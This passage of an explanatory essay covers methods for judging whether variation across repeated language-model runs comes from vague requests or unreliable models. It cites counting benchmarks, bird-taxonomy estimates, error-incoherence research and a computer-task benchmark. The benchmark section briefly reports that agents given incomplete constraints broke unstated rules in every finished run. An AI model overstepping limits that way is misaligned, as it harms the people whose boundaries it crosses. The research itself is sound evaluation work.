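- Gemma and GPT-3.5 included many ingredients from the other recipes, until Bach added two sentences telling them that the text contained several recipes and to ignore the rest.
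- With those sentences, Gemma disowned only "egg", but did so every time. Without them, it had listed egg in all ten runs and never disowned it.
- Llama disowned everything it had listed, with either prompt and at every temperature.

Llama answered no for every item, so its answers provide no evidence about its concept of an ingredient. It evidently handled yes-or-no questions differently from requests for a list. Repudiation also shows only that two answers conflict, not which one is wrong. For example, when a model lists beef as an ingredient of apple pie and then answers no when asked whether it is one, the second answer is correct.

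The two added sentences also show why it helps to reword a question. A careful reader would not have needed them, but they changed what most of the models listed. If a harmless rewording changes a total as much as it changed Gemma's lists, the total depends partly on the wording where it should depend on a counting rule. The tester has to check that the rewording is harmless, since "kinds of bread" and "varieties of bread" may call for different levels of detail.

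Most of these models were already old when Bach tested them, and a recipe is a much clearer source than a vague category. The results are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about current systems.

### Parts that outgrow the whole

Totals can also contradict one another. The Australian Institute of Marine Science notes that some published estimates of the number of species on coral reefs are higher than other estimates for all the oceans, and some for the oceans are higher than others for the whole planet. Different researchers made those estimates, so each of them may have held consistent beliefs. Such contradictions are harder to excuse when the numbers all come from a single model.

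*Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports a small test of this kind. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a low, middle and high estimate of the number of members in various groups of birds. Biologists group species into genera, genera into families and families into orders, so a genus can't have more species than its family. The author asked about each group in a separate session, which prevented a model from adjusting one answer to fit another.

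There were only two outright violations, both by Claude Haiku 4.5. But the check is easy to pass, since two unrelated numbers have an even chance of being in the right order. Some weaker models also treated a genus and its family as the same size. This is arithmetically possible, but it suggests that they had confused the two levels.

The test included settled groups and ones that taxonomists are still revising, such as *Accipiter*, a genus of hawks. Claude Sonnet 5 was much better calibrated than the other models on the settled groups, while Claude Opus 4.8 gave better estimates for the disputed ones. Sonnet's answers were both coherent and right in 22 of 28 cases, against 19 for Opus. With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance, and the author estimates that distinguishing the two models would take more than 3,000 observations.

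The disputed groups are also hard to score. The author compared the answers with one checklist, the IOC World Bird List, but didn't tell the models which checklist to use. A model that followed another authority on *Accipiter* could therefore seem to miscount. A wide range might reflect uncertainty about which checklist applied, or about how many species that checklist includes. Naming the checklist in the question would remove the first uncertainty.

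Weaker models also gave totals that were too low for some groups with extinct species, perhaps because they left those species out. Yet when the author asked about an entirely extinct group, the answer wasn't zero. The models may include extinct species only when the question clearly requires it, or they may have less information about these groups.

### Asking for the rule along with the total

A wide spread of totals is a good reason not to rely on any one of them, but on its own it doesn't show whether the model's concept is unstable or its knowledge is poor. A narrow spread shows that the model repeats a number, which it may have memorised. To learn more, a tester can ask in each run for a description of what was counted as well as the total.

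Suppose the stated rule was to count broad families in the runs that gave 40 and 90 types of bread, and regional varieties in the runs that gave 250, 600 and 2,000. Grouping the five totals this way accounts for 74% of the variance in their logarithms, by the same $R^2$ used for the forks in data analyses. But splitting five runs into two groups at random would account for 25% on average, so the 74% would be only suggestive. The totals in the regional varieties group still differ eightfold, which could reflect poor knowledge of regional breads or a rule that is still too loose.

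A model might also settle on a number first and then invent a rule to fit it. The tester can check by adding one of the rules to the request and rerunning it. If "count only broad families" produces totals close to 40 or 90, the rule probably influenced the original answers. If the totals still range from 40 to 2,000, the stated rules explain little of the spread.

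## Telling an undefined task from an unreliable model

Runs can also differ because the model is unreliable, even when the user has defined the task precisely. If that is the usual cause, variance is mainly evidence about the system, and rewriting the request will do little to reduce it. Good evidence supports this view, including large errors on tasks that leave no room for interpretation.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

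Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether advanced AI systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting inconsistently. They split a model's error on a question into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. The main measure, *error-incoherence*, is variance divided by total error.

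Suppose the correct answer is 100. A model that always answers 90 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 half the time has no bias and a variance of 100, so its error-incoherence is 1. The total error is the same for both.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Hard questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. The longer half of the runs had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although accuracy was similar.

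Larger models were not always steadier. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. When several attempts were averaged, variance fell in inverse proportion to their number and bias did not change.

The LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper shifts between this technical meaning of "incoherence" and the ordinary one. The difference matters because the technical measure is variance as a share of total error. If squared bias falls from 9 to 1 while variance stays at 1, error-incoherence rises from 10% to 50%, although the answers vary no more than before. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the particular models tested.

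Open-ended tasks pose a more basic difficulty because they may have no target against which to measure bias. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with definite targets because "bias is only defined relative to a target". When they removed the answer options from the safety questions, they could report only how much the answers varied.

The dermatitis question shows how error-incoherence depends on the choice of target. Suppose again that 400 patients are over 18 today and 250 were over 18 at diagnosis, and that a model returns 400 in 80% of runs and 250 in the rest. The variance is 3,600. Against a target of 400, the total error is 4,500 and error-incoherence is 80%. Against a target of 250, the total error is 18,000 and error-incoherence is 20%. The same runs look mostly erratic in the first case and mostly biased in the second, although every query is correct for its interpretation.

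*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that even a perfectly coherent system can give conflicting answers if a question is ambiguous or the system has no preference between the options. The study therefore uses a narrower test, in which a judge groups repeated answers so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from different groups. For most of the questions, indifference is an unlikely explanation for conflicting answers. Contradictions were especially clear in models with narrow extra training. The study suggests that some of the incoherence others have reported in ordinary frontier models may be ambiguity or indifference.

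### Tasks with nothing to interpret

Counting the items in a short list is about as well defined as a task can be. Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) tested it in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* with a benchmark called WhatCounts. Each list contains one kind of item, such as cities, chemicals, people's names or emojis, separated by vertical bars, with no duplicates and no items to exclude.

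They measured the gap between a model's accuracy on its best and worst kinds of item. They also tried naming the separator in the instructions and wrapping each item in a tag.

| Model | Original request | Separator named | Items tagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41 points | 40 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24 | 24 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 6 | 13 | 8 |

Only o3 had a gap above 40 points, and the smallest gaps may be partly chance. But the large ones can't come from the task definition, because a list of chemicals is no vaguer than a list of cities. Training the models further on unrelated data also changed which kinds of item they miscounted. WhatCounts compares different lists rather than repeated runs on one list, so it doesn't measure spread directly, but it does show that a model can fail for reasons unrelated to any ambiguity in the instructions.

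Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, found similar effects in GPT-4. They asked the model how often "mango" appeared in random lists of mangoes and peaches. With 20 items, GPT-4 was right in 48.2% of 500 trials. Putting the list before the question raised this to 76.2%, and replacing the fruits with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered it to 29.6%. Chance would move each figure by only about 4 points. They describe the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, the mistake of assuming that a result for one wording and one set of words holds for all equivalent ones.

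*Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* uses an even simpler test, in which models count the letters in a string of one repeated letter, such as "a, a, a, a". The test starts with 16 strings of roughly 32 letters and moves to longer ones while the average error stays below 5%. Dai and Fan named the resulting limit *Stable Counting Capacity*.

A later version of the work, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), tests every length in turn and defines a model's capacity as the length up to which it usually gives the exact count. The median capacity across 205 models was 50 and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 was almost always right up to 317 letters and failed soon afterwards. When Dai and Fan repeated the test near the limit for nine models, the limit moved by only 0.7% to 6%, so the point at which a model becomes unreliable can be quite stable.

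The wrong answers clustered. Many fell on certain round numbers regardless of the true count, and others were off by a fixed amount. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors. Distinct groups of answers can therefore appear even when a task has only one interpretation.

### Dividing the variance among several sources

A tester who runs one model on one request can't tell whether the model or the request causes the spread in results. Generalizability theory addresses this with a crossed design, in which every model attempts every task under every wording several times. The analysis then estimates how much of the variance comes from each source and each combination of sources. The formula that Zhou and colleagues applied to coding problems is the simplest case, with only problems and runs as sources.

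In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) works through a fuller example with simulated data. Three models score 120 short texts by learners of English, using four wordings of the same marking instructions and five runs for each combination, which gives 7,200 scores.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between the texts | 67.5% |
| Models disagreeing about which texts are better | 9.5% |
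| Run-to-run variation and anything unexplained | 6.7% |
| Some models giving higher scores overall | 4.8% |
| Particular combinations of text, wording and model | 4.5% |
| Some wordings leading to higher scores overall | 3.3% |
| Wordings changing which texts score better | 3.2% |
| Wordings affecting models' overall scores differently | 0.5% |

If the aim is to rank the texts, the reliability of the average score is

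$$G = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{tw}^2}{n_w} + \dfrac{\sigma_{tm}^2}{n_m} + \dfrac{\sigma_{twm}^2}{n_w n_m} + \dfrac{\sigma_r^2}{n_w n_m n_r}}$$

Here $t$ stands for texts, $w$ for wordings, $m$ for models and $r$ for runs, and each $n$ is the number used. The variances in the example are 1.089 for texts, 0.052 for text and wording, 0.154 for text and model, 0.072 for all three together, and 0.108 for runs. A single score therefore has a reliability of $1.089/1.475$, or 0.74. Averaging five runs raises it only to 0.78, while averaging four scores from two wordings and two models raises it to 0.88.

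Repeated runs of the same set-up agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 to 0.94, because each model's peculiar preferences stayed the same from run to run. Someone who only repeated one set-up would therefore have been much more confident in the results.

This kind of analysis shows where results vary but not why. Models will disagree about which texts are better if the marking instructions leave a criterion open and each model interprets it differently, or if some models are bad at judging texts. Repeated runs help separate stable disagreements from noise, which Stanford AIMS Lab notes is impossible with a single run per combination, but they don't distinguish between these two causes.

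Adding a definition does more than reword the task. Kishore treats a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a different instrument, and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) likewise requires all wordings to keep the same task. To learn whether the definition matters, the tester has to vary it deliberately and compare the results.

The shares of variance also depend on which models are compared. When Dai and Fan tested 16 models with 11 combinations of letter and separator, the model accounted for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of counting capacity and the combination for 6%. Among six models of similar ability, the model accounted for 39% and the combination for 30%.

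Run-to-run variance also depends on which outcome is measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that differences between runs of the same model accounted for 11% of the variance in originality but 34% of the variance in fluency, which in creativity research usually means the number of ideas. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality and 4% in fluency. This is roughly what one would expect if the prompts influenced the kind of ideas but left their number open, though unreliable models could also produce this pattern.

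Sometimes the variance comes from the language of the question rather than from the task or the model. In *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, Żatuchin (2026) analysed 12,933 AI answers about 20 brands, given to questions in eight languages. A program rated each answer as positive, neutral or negative. The language of the question accounted for 26.49% of the variance in the scores, and the brand for only 1.46%.

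Yet English answers, an eighth of the total, received 591 of the 668 negative scores. Without them, language's share of the variance fell to 5.07%. The program had learned to rate sentiment from tweets, and English was the only one of the eight languages in that training set. The English answers may really have been more negative, or the program may have been better at recognising negative English. We can't tell which from Żatuchin's data. The remaining 69% of the variance includes every interaction that the analysis left out, so it isn't pure run-to-run noise.

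### The same tasks with and without a gap

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied task definitions directly. They took 48 computer tasks with complete instructions and made six altered versions of each, with the goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or missing. They ran every version, including the originals, three times with each pairing of five models and four *harnesses* (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

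Their published rates show how often the three runs had mixed results, with some succeeding and some failing.

| Instructions | All three succeeded | Mixed | None succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 67.0% | 18.0% | 15.0% |
| Ambiguous goal | 10.8% | 28.9% | 60.3% |
| Missing goal | 3.4% | 20.4% | 76.2% |
| Ambiguous context | 14.2% | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Missing context | 7.2% | 27.1% | 65.7% |
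| Ambiguous constraints | 23.5% | 19.8% | 56.7% |
| Missing constraints | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Removing information from the instructions greatly reduced success but had much less effect on how often results were mixed. The rate of mixed results averaged 20.8% across the six altered versions, compared with 18.0% for complete instructions. If a gap in the instructions were 50% likely beforehand, seeing mixed results would raise that probability to only about 54% by Bayes' rule. When constraints were missing, results were uniform because every run that finished the task broke rules that the instructions had left out.

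These figures probably understate what we can learn from the spread between runs. Two failed runs get the same pass-or-fail score even if their outputs differ, perhaps because the model interpreted the goal differently each time. Comparing the files or reports the runs produced would better test whether an undefined task causes the spread.

Huang and colleagues also examined whether particular pairs of model and harness did better or worse than the averages for each would predict. The typical difference from the prediction was 7.9 percentage points with complete instructions and at most 7.6 in the altered versions, so gaps in the instructions didn't uniformly increase these differences. Even with complete instructions, DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded in 81% of runs with the harness NanoBot and 35% with OpenClaw.

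However, low success rates leave less room for departures. With missing goals, the typical departure was 3.4 points on an average success rate of only 12.5%, which is proportionally larger than 7.9 points on an average of 76.5%.

### Six tests

No single comparison reliably tells an undefined task from an unreliable model, but these six can narrow down the cause of the variance. They apply once the tester has checked the scoring, for example by having a person compare some of the answers.

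| Test | Prediction if the task is open | Prediction if the model is unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Run a similar task with a known boundary | Much less spread on the control task | About as much spread on the control task |
| Add a definition | Spread falls, especially on the disputed items | Spread stays about the same |
| Compare several models | Capable models give different but defensible answers | Better models vary less and agree on the correct answer |
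| Look at the pattern of results | Groups match different interpretations | Smooth scatter, or groups with no interpretation behind them |
| Ask each run for its counting rule | Different results come with different rules | The same rule comes with different results |
| Allow more effort | Much of the spread remains | Spread falls |

A control should resemble the original request in subject and size. For "List the countries of Europe", a suitable control is "List the members of the Council of Europe", which has more than 40 members and an official list of them. If ten runs of the control give the same list but ten runs of the original request differ over Kosovo and Turkey, the model can evidently list that many countries, and the differences are more likely to come from the question than from the model.

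The bread task needs a control with more possible answers. "List the cheeses with an EU protected name" would work because the European Union's register of protected food names sets a fixed boundary and includes well over a hundred cheeses. If the cheese lists vary as much as the bread lists, the variation in the bread lists is little evidence of a gap in the task's definition. But obscure cheeses may be harder to recall than common breads, and o3's 41-point gap in WhatCounts shows how much a change of subject alone can matter, so using several controls is safer than relying on one.

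### Adding a definition to Europe and bread

Changing the European request to "List the UN members with a capital in Europe" should remove Kosovo and Vatican City, which aren't UN members, and Turkey and Kazakhstan, whose capitals are in Asia. The new wording doesn't settle whether to include Cyprus, Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan, because people disagree about which continent their capitals are in, so the answer could still have 43 to 47 entries. Adding "Treat Cyprus and the Caucasus as part of Asia" leaves exactly 43.

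So if the variation comes from an undefined task, Kosovo and Turkey should disappear from the lists after the first change, while Georgia may keep appearing in some lists and not others until the second. That pattern would be much better evidence of an undefined task than a general fall in spread. A list that still omits Moldova after both changes contains a mistake.

A definition of the bread task must specify three things, which are what counts as bread, when two breads are the same type, and where to stop. "List 30 types of bread" specifies only the length, so all ten lists would have 30 entries, but the names could differ as much as before.

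An added sentence can also reduce spread by *anchoring*, which means pulling answers towards a suggested value. If the request mentions that there are about 200 types of bread, the totals will probably gather around 200, even though the sentence doesn't settle whether sourdough is a type. One check is whether a rule has the right effect on cases it doesn't mention. "Breads made with the same flour and raised in the same way are one type" should make every run merge the baguette and the ficelle. If the totals converge but only some runs merge those two, the sentence has probably anchored the total without defining a type of bread.

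Extra structure can help a model with a task that was already clear, so a fall in spread doesn't prove that the first version left something undefined. In WhatCounts, DeepSeek-V3's gap fell from 14 points to 3 when Ríos-García and colleagues tagged the items, though the original lists could be read only one way.

Small samples also don't reliably show a fall in variance. If the logarithms of the bread totals follow a bell curve, then with five runs before the change and five after, the variance must change by a factor of about 9.6 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. With ten runs each, the factor is about 4.0, and with twenty it is about 2.5.

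### Reading the other results

Suppose two models are repeatedly asked to list the countries of Europe, and one includes Kosovo in every run while the other never does. Run-to-run noise can't explain the disagreement, because each model is consistent. Both answers are defensible, which suggests that the question doesn't specify what counts as a country. If one of the models always omits Moldova, however, it is making a consistent error.

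The distinction is harder to draw for concepts that nobody has defined precisely. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from several providers scored the text of the same calls on a range of qualities. On average, only 34.4% of the variation in a score came from differences between the calls, and for integrity the figure was 13%. The models may have applied different standards of integrity, or some may have judged it badly.

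Agreement between models doesn't prove that a task is clear either, because models with overlapping training data may share the same flaws, as Kishore warns. For example, if every model leaves banana bread off its list, that doesn't settle whether banana bread is a type of bread.

Groups of results suggest an undefined task when the tester can trace them to a choice the task left open, as with dollars and shares in the trading-volume study. Mistakes can also form groups, as with Gemini's answers that were exactly 100 too low. An undefined task can also produce a smooth scatter. Bread, for example, has no small set of standard boundaries, so runs may stop almost anywhere.

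Asking for the counting rule would help in both cases. Gemini would presumably give the same rule for the letters whether its answer was right or 100 too low. The rules given for bread might differ from run to run, and adding each one to the request would show whether it had affected the total.

Spread that survives extra reasoning effort may still come from the model rather than from an undefined task. Hägele and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Dai and Fan compared 77 models on counting letters, with reasoning switched on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. In WhatCounts, more effort tended to widen o3's gap.

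The tester should also set the effort in advance. Sorting finished runs by length can mislead, because going wrong can make a run longer. On an open task, extra effort may even increase the spread, since some runs could add obscure regional breads while others stop at the familiar ones.

### When both are at fault

Many requests are probably both underspecified and too hard for the model to do reliably. Suppose adding a counting rule cuts the standard deviation of the logarithms of the bread totals from 1.54 to 0.5. The variance then falls from 2.37 to 0.25, or by 89%. If the change isn't just chance, anchoring or extra help, most of the original spread came from the missing rule. The remaining 11% could come from poor recall or from something the new rule still leaves open.

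A definition can also make a task harder. A model that knows which countries people usually call European may be less sure where their capitals are, or which states belong to the United Nations. A definition that relies on these facts might stop the lists differing over Kosovo but introduce mistakes elsewhere, so that the lists vary about as much overall. A tester who compared only the overall variation would blame the model alone. Comparing the lists name by name would show that the definition had resolved the disagreement over Kosovo but caused new ones.
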